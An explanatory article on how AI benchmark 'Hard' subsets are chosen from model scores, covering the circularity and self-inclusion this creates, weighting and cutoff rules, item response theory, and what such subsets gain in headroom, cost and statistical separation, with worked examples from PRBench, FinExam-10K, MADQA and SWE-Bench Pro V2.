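# Hard subsets of AI benchmarks chosen by average model score, and the circularity this creates

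## Hard subsets built from model scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Each question or task, called an *item*, gets its own score. Some items have one right answer, so the score is 1 or 0. Others require a piece of writing, such as legal advice, and a grader can give partial credit. A model's score on the benchmark is usually the plain average of its item scores.

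Some benchmarks have a "Hard" version, a smaller set of items taken from the full one. Developers often choose these items by model score rather than having someone who knows the subject pick out the difficult questions. They run a group of models on every item, keep the items with the lowest average scores, and then report the same models' scores on those items.

The raw material for this is a *score matrix*, the table of every model's score on every item. Here is an invented one, with three models and six items:

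| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.53 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Model C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Item mean | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Models A, B and C are the *panel*, the models whose scores rank the items by difficulty. The bottom row holds the *item means*, which are the panel's average scores on each item. If $x_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on item $j$, and the panel has $M$ models, then the item mean is

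$$m_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} x_{ij}.$$

Suppose the authors want a *hard subset* of half the items. They choose items 2, 4 and 5, which have the lowest item means. Items 1, 3 and 6 form the *standard part*. A model released a year later can take the same test, but it is an *outside model* because the authors didn't use its scores to choose the items.

### PRBench

A standard case is PRBench (Professional Reasoning Bench), which the data company Scale AI released in November 2025. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals to write 600 finance items and 500 legal ones, to test models on the sort of question people bring to a lawyer or a financial adviser. The legal contributors all had a law degree, and the finance contributors had a master's degree, a chartered analyst's qualification or at least six years of experience. About 30% of the items are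 conversations of several turns, in which an open-source model supplied the earlier replies and the model under test writes the last one.

In one finance item, for example, government bonds suddenly fall in value and lenders demand more collateral. The model must explain how a firm can keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum without a forced sale of assets. The question has no single right answer, so the expert who wrote it also wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight between −10 and +10. A reply earns 10 points for defining the ratio correctly and 7 for recommending secured borrowing that the firm arranged in advance. Criteria with negative weights deduct points for content that a good answer would not contain, such as a discussion of an irrelevant tax provision.

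A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, acts as the judge and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The score on an item is the total weight of the met criteria, divided by the total of the positive weights:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k c_k w_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 if the reply meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The $\max$ in the denominator leaves negative weights out of the total. For example, if a rubric has weights of +10, +7, +3 and −5, a reply that meets every criterion except the +7 one scores (10 + 3 − 5)/20, or 0.40. The model's overall score is the average of $s$ over all items, with a floor at zero.

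Akyürek and colleagues had experts who had not written the items review the criteria, and these experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. On 101 items, the team also compared the judge's marks with those of two experts, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Kappa was 0.60 between the judge and the experts, and 0.59 between the two experts.

Akyürek and colleagues describe their rule for the hard subset in one sentence. They ran 20 models on the benchmark, ordered the items by average score across all the models evaluated in the paper, and labeled the lowest-scoring half of each domain "Hard" (300 finance items and 250 legal items). The experts who wrote and reviewed the questions did not choose which ones counted as difficult. They credit the procedure to HealthBench, an earlier rubric benchmark for health care. Other benchmarks use different cut-offs and rules,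 and some of those rules don't involve an average.

On the full sets the best scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On Hard they were 0.39 and 0.37. The same model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, holds all four of these scores: Scale AI's announcement has it at 0.51 and 0.50 on the full sets, and on Scale AI's leaderboard page it leads both Hard subsets. (Newer models have since gone higher on the legal leaderboard.) This makes it possible to work out a number that appears in neither the abstract nor the announcement, namely how the best model did on the items that are *not* in the hard subset. The overall score is an average over items, and each hard subset is half of its domain, so the full score must lie midway between the scores on the two halves. For finance,

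$$0.51 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.39) + \tfrac{1}{2}x, \qquad x = 0.63.$$

| Domain | Items | Items in Hard | GPT-5 Pro, all items | GPT-5 Pro, Hard | GPT-5 Pro, standard part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 600 | 300 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Legal | 500 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The published scores have two decimals, so rounding could shift the 0.63 by about 0.015 either way.

The same set of answers gives three figures for finance: 0.63, 0.51 and 0.39. In the abstract, Akyürek and colleagues give only the lowest, writing of "substantial room for improvement" and of top scores of "only" 0.39 and 0.37. The conference version of *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2026) kept this wording. Evaluation researchers call this room for improvement *headroom*, the difference between the best current score and the highest attainable score. If a perfect 1.0 is attainable, GPT-5 Pro leaves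 a headroom of 0.49 on the full finance set and 0.61 on Hard. The extra 0.12 comes from selecting a subset of the existing questions.

Readers who don't start with the paper are unlikely to learn how the Hard subset was chosen. Scale AI describes it as "specifically designed to test frontier models" on the leaderboard page and as "the most challenging tasks" on the *PRBench* code page, but doesn't give the selection rule on either. In the announcement, Scale AI presents the drop in scores from the full sets to Hard as a discovery about the models, saying they can handle standard queries but "stumble when faced with true complexity".

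### Two forms of circularity

The models' lower average score on Hard is an example of circularity *by definition*, because it follows from how the subset was chosen. Hard is the half of the items with the lowest average scores across these same models. Their average on that half cannot be higher than their average on the whole list, and it is lower unless every item has the same average score. This holds for any score matrix, whatever the questions are about and however good the models are. If twenty coins were each tossed once for each of 600 questions, with heads counted as correct, the coins would also score lower on the half of the questions with the fewest heads.

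The size of the drop does provide some information, since a gap of 0.24 between the two halves would be surprising if all 600 finance questions were about equally difficult for the models. But a question can have a low average score because it is complex, because it depends on an obscure fact, or because its rubric is strict or wrong, and sorting by score doesn't distinguish between these causes. Someone would have to read the questions to establish that the models scored low because of "true complexity".

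Circularity also arises *by arithmetic*, separately for each model on the panel. A model's own score is part of every item mean, so it helps determine which items that model will then be tested on. This is *self-inclusion*, and the invented matrix above contains a case of it. Model A scored only 0.2 on item 2, while B and C did reasonably well. A's score pulls the item mean down to 0.40, which puts item 2 in the hard subset, where A's average is 0.30. If B and C alone rank the items, the mean for item 2 rises to 0.50 and the mean for item 3 falls to 0.40, so the hard subset becomes items 3, 4 and 5. A's average on those items is 0.47, although none of its answers have changed.

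Selection tends to lower a panel model's score on Hard, because items where the model happened to do badly are more likely to be included and items where it happened to do well are more likely to be left out. The effect looks so large in the invented case because each of the three models contributes a third of the item mean. PRBench uses 20 models, so a change from 1 to 0 in one model's score on an item lowers that item's mean by 0.05, which changes the subset only if the item was already close to the cut-off. The calculation of the total effect over hundreds of items comes later.

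Scale AI reports that *every* model's score dropped on Hard, but self-inclusion makes this weaker evidence of shared difficulty than it first appears. The definition guarantees a drop only in the panel's average, and a model with unusual strengths could in principle do better on the items that the others failed. All 20 models may well find the same things difficult. However, nearly all of the 20 coins would also drop, even though coins have no shared difficulties, because each coin's own bad tosses helped put items into the subset.

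Neither form applies in the same way to an outside model, because its scores are not in the item means. The rule does not force it to do badly on Hard, so a reader could not have known from the rule alone that it would.

### Earlier hard sets

Before large language models were in common use, researchers were already choosing test questions that programs got wrong. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of 7,787 science questions from school tests, nearly all multiple choice with four options, split into an Easy Set and a Challenge Set. Two simple programs decided the split. One searched a large body of web text for a sentence resembling the question combined with an answer option. The other measured how often words from the question appear close to words from the option. Questions that either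 program got right went into the Easy Set, and the 2,590 that both got wrong became the Challenge Set. A question about what a barometer measures was in the Easy Set because many sentences on the web mention barometers and air pressure together. The Challenge Set included a question about which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it (its luster), partly because "mineral" often appears near "hardness", a wrong option.

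On the Challenge Set's test questions, the two programs scored 1.02% and 2.03%, while guessing would have scored about 25%. They scored above zero only because ties between options earned partial credit. These scores are circular because the same programs were used to select the questions, and Clark and colleagues marked them in the results table with a note that the programs had defined the dataset. When they reran the search program with a different body of text, its score rose from 1.02% to 20.26%. Nearly all of the gap between the search program and guessing therefore came from selecting the questions with that exact program and text.

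None of the other systems they tried did significantly better than guessing either. Clark and colleagues attributed this partly to the fact that almost all of these systems began with a simple text search, so they tended to fail where the search program failed. PRBench states its rule but does not mark the Hard scores of its 20 models in a comparable way, although all 20 were on the panel.

BIG-Bench Hard (2022) applied a similar idea to whole tasks, each with many questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes its source, BIG-bench, as a community collection of 204 tasks by 450 authors. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), BIG-Bench Hard excluded tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores for comparison, or answers that a program couldn't check by multiple choice or exact match. A final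 exclusion made the set hard by removing every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater, which left 23 tasks. This criterion used the best model's score relative to a human score, not an average over models, but it still selected tasks on which the models of the time had fallen short.

Both sets are now easy for leading models. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a condensed selection of ARC Challenge questions in spring 2026. Through the developers' APIs, the systems averaged 99.0% and the weakest scored 97.1%. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), which replaces each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one, notes that by February 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on the older set and developers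 had stopped including it in their reports. Even fairly small models with no training as assistants now do well on both sets. The best of seven such models in *No Second Run* (2026) scores 97.01% on the ARC Challenge Set and 86.35% on BIG-Bench Hard.

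## Rules for dividing items into a hard and a standard part

To build a hard subset, developers collect the panel's scores, combine them into one number per item, rank the items by that number, choose a cutoff and freeze the result. PRBench has the simplest version, which takes an unweighted mean and cuts the list at the halfway point. Other teams weight the models differently or choose another cutoff, so the same answers can produce a different list of "hard" questions.

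### Collecting the scores

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) document each step in unusual detail in *FINEXAM-10K*. Their benchmark has 10,198 multiple-choice questions from preparation material for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) program, which has three levels, and the Financial Risk Manager (FRM) certification, which has two parts. They put every question once to each of 17 models, ten of which they reached through an API and seven of which they ran on their own hardware.

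An item's mean score, and therefore whether it looks hard, depends on the settings used to run the models as well as on the choice of models. The local models could write at most 8,192 tokens (word fragments) per answer. Lin and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model ran out of room or gave no readable choice of option. This leaves no empty cells in the score matrix, but it can make a question that needs long working look harder than it is. The team also ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning on low and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning on high.

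### Combining the scores on each item

In a flat mean, each of the 17 models has a weight of 1/17. The drawback is that the most common type of model on the panel has the most influence on which items count as hard. Lin and colleagues wanted to stop the ten API models from outweighing the seven local ones, so they averaged each group separately and gave each average a weight of one half:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i \in \text{API}} x_{ij} + \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i \in \text{local}} x_{ij}\right)$$

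The scores $x_{ij}$ are all 1 or 0 here. Each API model now has a weight of 1/20 and each local model 1/14, so one local model counts for about 1.4 API models. The local models are also weaker, averaging 64% on the full benchmark against 79% for the API group, and five of the seven are fairly small models specialized in finance. This weighting therefore defines "hard" somewhat more by what weaker models get wrong.

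The threshold for Hard in FinExam-10K is a mean score of one third. If five API models and one local model answer a question correctly, its flat mean is 6/17, or 0.35, and its group-balanced mean is 0.32, so it is Hard only under the group-balanced rule. If five local models and no API models answer correctly, the flat mean is 0.29 and the group-balanced mean is 0.36, so the question is Hard only under the flat rule.

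Lin and colleagues also tried a third weighting, with separate groups for the API models, the five finance models and OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models. The weights in this table follow from the group sizes:

| Weighting | One API model | One GPT-OSS model | One finance model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat mean | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6,826 | 2,025 | 1,347 |
| Two groups (adopted) | 5.0% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 6,578 | 2,183 | 1,437 |
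| Three groups | 3.3% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 6,757 | 1,714 | 1,727 |

Replacing the flat mean with the three-group version makes the Hard set 28% larger without changing any model's answers. None of these weightings is the correct one. Lin and colleagues describe their grouping as a balancing device, not a classification of ability, and it partly reflects the hardware they had. DeepSeek-R1 has public weights but is in the API group because it was too large for their machines.

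A different approach is to add a term for how much the models disagree. Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *LingLanMedBench*, collected 25,620 items on traditional Chinese medicine, in 13 subtasks. They scored each item's difficulty from the results of 14 models:

$$D_j = (1 - \mu_j) + 0.5\,\sigma_j$$

The item mean is $\mu_j$, and $\sigma_j$ is the variance of the 14 scores. Hua and colleagues define $\sigma$ this way in both the main text and the supplement, although the symbol usually stands for the standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

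Under either reading, the formula can rank an item as harder even though the models did better on it. If all 14 models score 0.30 on a partial-credit question, there is no spread and $D$ is 0.70. If seven models score 0.70 on another question and seven score zero, the mean is higher, at 0.35, but $D$ is also higher, at 0.71 with the variance or 0.83 with the standard deviation. This is useful for a team that wants questions that separate the models, but it means $D$ measures both difficulty and disagreement among the models.

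For questions that are simply right or wrong, the two readings behave quite differently. The variance is then $\mu(1-\mu)$, and $D$ falls steadily as the mean rises (its slope is $-0.5 - \mu$, which is always negative). The spread term therefore has no effect on the order, and the ranking is the same as with the flat mean. With the standard deviation, the order changes at the hard end:

| Models correct, out of 14 | $D$ with variance | $D$ with standard deviation |
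|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Under the standard deviation, a question that no model solved would rank as easier than one that one or two models solved. This probably made little difference to which single-choice items ended up in the final subset. Even on the lowest-scoring single-choice subtask, the 14 models average 14% on Hard, which means about two models answer each item correctly. The selection almost certainly extends to items that three or more models solved, so it includes all the items on which the two readings disagree.

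### Ranking and cutting

Hua and colleagues used a quota, taking the 400 items with the highest $D$ in each subtask as Hard. This gives 5,200 items, about a fifth of the benchmark. When a subtask is scored right or wrong, 14 models can produce only 15 different mean scores for its roughly 2,000 items, so many items tie. A cut at exactly 400 will usually fall inside a group of tied items, and which of them count as Hard then depends on something arbitrary, such as their order in the file. Ties are rarer with partial credit, as in PRBench.

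The larger problem is that a quota produces a Hard set however easy the items are. One subtask consists of 1,832 questions from China's national licensing examination for traditional medicine. DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 95.5% on the full set and 81.0% on the 400 "Hard" questions, where the 14 models average 51%. The same models average 14% on the 400 Hard single-choice questions about Chinese patent medicines. The Hard label therefore means only that the items were the hardest in their subtask.

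Lin and colleagues instead divide items by fixed thresholds. An item is Hard if its group-balanced mean is one third or lower, Easy if it is two thirds or higher, and Medium otherwise. This gives 1,437 Hard items (14.1%), and the other 8,761 form the standard part. "Hard" therefore refers to a fixed range of scores, and items with the same mean always go in the same part.

The disadvantage is that the set can run empty as models improve. On every Hard item, the panel's error rate is at least two thirds. If the panel's average score over the whole benchmark is $\bar{s}$, the share of Hard items $h$ therefore has to satisfy

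$$\tfrac{2}{3}h \le 1 - \bar{s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h \le 1.5\,(1 - \bar{s}).$$

If a future panel averaged 90%, at most 15% of the items could be Hard. At 99%, the maximum would be 1.5%, or 152 of the 10,198 questions, and the actual number could be much lower. A rule that fills a fixed quota, such as 400 items or half of all items, would still select that many.

Developers can postpone this by freezing the subset. Lin and colleagues store the score matrix with a checksum, which reveals any later change, and review the benchmark every quarter under a new version number. While the subset is frozen, developers can compare the scores of newer and older models on the same items. If developers re-ran a quota with each new generation of models, the Hard set would keep filling with items the latest models got wrong, and scores could stay flat while the models improved.

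### Reserving places for unsolved items

A rule can also combine a threshold with a quota. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a benchmark of 2,250 human-written questions about 800 PDF documents. Because running every question is expensive, the test set was limited to 500 questions. These were selected using the answers of 16 models and were intended to remain useful as models improved.

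The first 100 places went to items that at most 10% of the models solved, which with 16 models means one or none. The other 400 went to items with high *discrimination*, meaning that strong models tend to get them right and weak models tend to get them wrong. The measure is a correlation across the models:

$$r_j = \mathrm{corr}\left(x_{ij},\ \sum_{k \ne j} x_{ik}\right)$$

This compares each model's result on item $j$ with its total on all the other items. If the total included item $j$, the item would correlate partly with itself, which is a small version of the self-inclusion problem with items in place of models. To cover a range of difficulty, the procedure divides the items above the 10% line into nine equal bands by item mean and takes the most discriminating items from each.

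The reserve is necessary because discrimination is unreliable for the hardest items. If no model solves an item, every score is zero and the correlation is undefined. If only one model solves it, the correlation depends on that single success. Without reserved places, a rule based on discrimination would tend to exclude the questions that leave room for future models to improve.

The resulting test set ranks models much as the full benchmark does, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* describes the 100 reserved items as ones that no current model can solve, but the rule also admits items that one model solved. The best agent scores 82.2% on the 500 questions, slightly more than the 80% it could reach without solving any reserved items. People who received the right pages answered 99.4% of the test correctly,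 so nearly all the reserved questions have a findable answer.

### Item response theory

In educational testing, the usual way to estimate difficulty is *item response theory*, which treats each answer as the result of a contest between the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the item. In its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, item $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$, and

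$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\theta_i - b_j))}.$$

If a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, its chance of a correct answer is 50%. With one unit more ability the chance is 73%, and with two units more it is 88%. The chance depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves it unchanged, and researchers have to choose where zero is. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, make the abilities of their nine reference models add up to zero. They estimate the difficulties from 40 attempts by each model at each item, and can then place a new model on the same scale without changing the difficulties.

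The Rasch model is closer than it looks to the ordinary benchmark practice of summarizing models by total score. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that the Rasch formula follows from the assumption that an AI model's total score contains all the information about its ability.

One might expect estimated difficulties to give a better ranking than plain item means. When every model answers every item, however, they give the same ranking. The standard method, maximum likelihood, chooses the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable. Setting the derivative for $b_j$ to zero gives

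$$\sum_i \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\theta_i - b_j))} = \sum_i x_{ij}.$$

The left side is the number of correct answers the formula predicts for item $j$, and the right side is the number the models gave. Because the same models answered every item, the left side is the same function of difficulty for all items, and it falls as difficulty rises. So an item with fewer correct answers has a higher estimated difficulty. An item that no model solved has no finite estimate, but it still belongs at the top of the difficulty ranking. On a full matrix of right-or-wrong scores, fitting a Rasch model to choose the lowest half is therefore unnecessary, because ranking items by average score selects the same half.

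This result applies to the flat mean. In a Rasch model, a question solved by five API models and one local model is as difficult as one solved by one API model and five local models, since both have six correct answers. Under FinExam-10K's group-balanced rule, the first question scores 0.32 and the second 0.41. Models in which items also differ in discrimination can depart from the flat mean too.

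Gaps in the matrix break the equivalence. Suppose a strong model has ability 2 and a weak one has ability 0, and a team saves money by running each of them on only one of two items:

| | Difficulty | Strong model's chance | Weak model's chance | Expected mean, both models | Model actually run | Expected mean, with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.31 | Strong | 0.50 |
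| Item B | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.60 | Weak | 0.38 |

Item A is much harder, but item B looks harder in the incomplete data because only the weak model tried it. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) makes the corresponding point about models' average scores. A simple average is unbiased only if every model answered every item or if the missing answers are unrelated to difficulty.

Item response theory can correct for gaps because the ability of the test-taker cancels out when the same test-taker answers two items. In the Rasch model, the odds of success on item $j$ are $\exp(\theta_i - b_j)$. Take a model that got exactly one of items $j$ and $k$ right. The odds that it failed $j$ and solved $k$, and not the reverse, are

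$$\frac{\exp(\theta_i - b_k)}{\exp(\theta_i - b_j)} = \exp(b_j - b_k),$$

which contains no ability at all. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) applies a method that relies on this. It pairs up each respondent's items at random, keeps the pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and works out the difficulties from those comparisons. The method does need overlap. In the table above, no model tried both items, so nothing in the data can show which is harder unless other models and items connect them. A plain average would still give two numbers, with no warning that they are not comparable.

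### How stable the ordering is

FinExam-10K has no gaps, so the remaining doubt is how much its ordering depends on the weighting and the choice of the 17 models. Lin and colleagues checked this in three ways.

The adopted rule puts 95.8% of items in the same band as the flat mean does, and 90.8% in the same band as the three-group weighting does. The Spearman correlations between its scores and theirs are 0.998 and 0.991, respectively. These figures overstate the stability of the Hard set, because nearly two thirds of the items are Easy and most of those are far from any threshold. The three-group weighting produces 290 more Hard items than the adopted rule, so at least 17% of its Hard set is not in the adopted one, even though the two orderings are almost identical.

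The second check was to divide the panel at random into groups of eight and nine models, rank the items separately with each group, and correlate the two rankings. Over 200 random divisions, the average correlation was 0.821, with a range from 0.737 to 0.849. A half-sized panel is noisier than the full one, so Lin and colleagues applied the Spearman–Brown correction, which estimates the reliability of the whole panel from the correlation $r$ between its halves:

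$$\frac{2r}{1 + r} = \frac{2 \times 0.821}{1.821} = 0.902$$

Roughly speaking, 0.902 is the expected correlation between this ordering and one from another 17 models of the same kind. That is high, but a fair number of items near the cut could still move between the hard and standard parts.

Finally, they removed one model at a time and compared the 16-model ordering with the full one. The lowest correlation was 0.983, and they conclude that no single model determines the ordering. That conclusion is right, but the correlation would be high for almost any panel of this size because the two orderings share 16 models. If coin flips replaced the 17 models' answers, with the same group weights, the lowest correlation would still be about 0.95, but the split-half correlation would be close to zero. The observed split-half correlation of 0.821 is therefore much better evidence that the same questions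 are hard for different models.

### Stable for models, not necessarily for people

All these checks compare models with other models. If the models learned from similar text and have similar weaknesses, questions will rank in a similar order of difficulty for all of them, but that order might be different for people. A question that nobody could answer because a table is missing would also rank as hard for every model, and the Hard set in FinExam-10K contains many of these.

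Lin and colleagues compared their three bands with the five examination stages, which reflect the order in which human candidates study the material. The association was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.174 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). In the CFA program, 9.8% of Level I questions are Hard, compared with 25.5% at Level II and 19.9% at Level III. In the FRM program, the share rises from 8.7% in Part I to 14.5% in Part II.

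This shows that the bands are not a copy of the curriculum, but it doesn't establish how they relate to difficulty for people. The stage is a poor measure of that difficulty because candidates reach Level III only after passing the earlier levels, and every stage contains both easy and hard questions. Establishing the relationship would require people's answers to the individual items, and Lin and colleagues list this as a limitation.

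Such data must include many answers to each question. *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) uses Rasch difficulties estimated from students' answers. It excludes questions with fewer than 200 responses, and the remaining questions have a median of 2,155. The standard error, or typical size of the estimation error, averages 0.061 on a scale where the difficulties run from about −2.9 to 2.0. With one answer from each of 17 respondents, the standard error in a Rasch model could not be much below $1/\sqrt{17 \times 0.25}$, or 0.49, which is about eight times as large. Adding more models would reduce the error, but the estimates would still measure difficulty for models rather than for students.

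Human annotators and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 82% on MADQA's 500 test questions when using the same search tool. However, they disagreed on 107 questions, of which the humans alone solved 54 and the model alone solved 53. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 between the humans and the model, compared with about 0.43 between pairs of models with similar accuracy. The selection of the test set may have widened this gap, since it favored questions that nearly all the models failed or that separated strong models from weak ones, and both kinds tend to raise agreement between models. Even so, the humans and the model solved noticeably different sets of questions, so ranking questions by model failures would have been an unreliable guide to which ones the humans found hard.

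## What a hard subset gains in headroom, cost and separation

Hard subsets are meant to address benchmark *saturation*. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models score near the ceiling and too close together to separate statistically. They found saturation in 29 of the 60 language benchmarks they studied. Keeping only a benchmark's harder items should leave more headroom, lower the cost of each run, and widen the gaps between models.

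### Headroom and cost

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the items in a typical test nearly every model solves. They ran 12 models of very different strength on 23,250 items pooled from 18 benchmarks that ask questions about images. The models' average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the items.

MMGist keeps 7,262 items, or 31% of the pool. Its filters removed 9,465 items that models could often answer without seeing the image, then 4,954 of the remaining items that were above the 90% line, and finally 1,569 that human reviewers confirmed as faulty. MMGist is not strictly a hard subset, because only one of its filters uses difficulty, and that filter drops the easiest items instead of keeping the hardest.

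Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 27 models tested, scored 77.3 on the full benchmark and 65.2 on the hard subset, which raises its headroom from 22.7 points to 34.8. The order of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Removing saturated items has little effect on the order because an item that every model solves adds the same amount to every score.

Yuan and colleagues also report that discrimination between models improved by 78%, as measured by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean. Most of the improvement comes from the drop in the mean from 62.0 to 41.7. The standard deviation rose by only 20%, from 9.6 points to 11.5.

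A hard subset also saves compute and money. One run of Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on all 18 benchmarks took 775 hours of GPU time. At the same GPU time per item, MMGist would take about 240 hours. Agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, can be far more expensive to run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) lists a single run on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks, that cost $2,829. Some teams therefore run only the hard part of a benchmark. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) tests a medical assistant on only the 1,000 items of HealthBench Hard and gives inference cost as one reason.

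### SWE-Bench Pro V2's Hard split

The claim about separation is easiest to check on a benchmark with published scores for both the full set and the hard subset. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) is a revision of a widely used set of programming tasks from real software projects. An agent changes the code to meet a written request, and hidden tests are run to check whether the change works. After many repairs and removals, 642 tasks remain.

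A task qualified for the Hard split if at least two of five model families failed it across runs, a rule that does not use average scores. Expert review removed three of the 54 qualifying tasks, leaving 51 (8% of the benchmark).

Dan and colleagues tested 11 systems, each a model with a particular effort setting and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. In the table below, the scores on the other 591 tasks and the intervals for Hard were calculated from the published percentages. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals, the type Dan and colleagues use for the full set.

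| System | All 642 | Other 591 | Hard 51 | 95% interval on Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 89.7–99.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 81.5–96.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 88.2 | 76.6–94.5 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 96.9 | 97.5 | 90.2 | 79.0–95.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 84.3 | 72.0–91.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.5 | 96.6 | 82.4 | 69.7–90.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9 | 98.0 | 58.8 | 45.2–71.2 |
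| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 76.6–94.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 92.4 | 92.9 | 86.3 | 74.3–93.2 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 92.7 | 56.9 | 43.3–69.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 52.9 | 39.5–65.9 |

The Hard split adds almost no headroom for the top models. Claude Opus 5 fails four tasks on the full set and one on Hard. Dan and colleagues edited the instructions of 39 of the 51 tasks after selecting them, which may partly explain why these scores are so high.

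The systems' scores span 12 points on the full set and 45 on Hard, but just over half of those 45 points come from a single gap between two groups. Eight systems solve between 42 and 50 of the Hard tasks, and the other three solve between 27 and 30. One task is worth two points on Hard, and the intervals of the upper eight all overlap.

### Wider gaps and larger errors

Whether a test separates two systems depends on the size of the gap relative to its uncertainty. If systems A and B solve shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of $n$ tasks, and their errors are independent, the usual measure is

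$$z = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \dfrac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}}.$$

The denominator is the standard error of the gap. By convention, a $z$ above 1.96 counts as significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

Two pairs from the table make a good comparison, because both are exactly 13 tasks apart on the full set. (The last column is for a paired test, which comes up below.)

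| Pair | Tasks | Solved | Gap, points | Standard error | $z$ | Paired $z$, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 v GPT-5.6-Sol | All 642 | 626 v 613 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.9–3.6 |
| | Hard 51 | 45 v 42 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 0.8 | 0.8–1.7 |
| GPT-6-Astra v Gemini 3.8 Flash | All 642 | 622 v 609 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.8–3.0 |
| | Hard 51 | 46 v 30 | 31.4 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 3.1–4.0 |

For Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6-Sol, the gap is three times as wide on Hard as on the full set, but the comparison is much weaker because the standard error is almost seven times as large. Having 51 tasks instead of 642 multiplies the error by 3.5, and the rest of the increase comes from the lower scores, since results vary more when a system solves 85% of the tasks than when it solves 97%. A gap between two systems at this level would have to be about seven times as wide on Hard to be as detectable as on the full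 set. The gap between GPT-6-Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is more than 15 times as wide, so that comparison becomes clearer.

The leading model in each pair is ahead by 13 tasks overall, but the two leads are distributed differently. Kimi K3 leads by three tasks on Hard and by ten on the rest, so looking only at Hard discards most of its lead. GPT-6-Astra leads by 16 on Hard and trails by three on the rest. Some of its advantage on Hard could come from choosing tasks that similar models had failed, a problem discussed in the section on the choice of models.

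### Comparing the same tasks

The calculation above treats the two systems as if they had taken different tests. They took the same one, and systems tend to fail the same tasks. A *paired* test uses this by comparing the results task by task. If only A solves $b$ of the tasks and only B solves $c$ of them, then

$$z_{\text{paired}} = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

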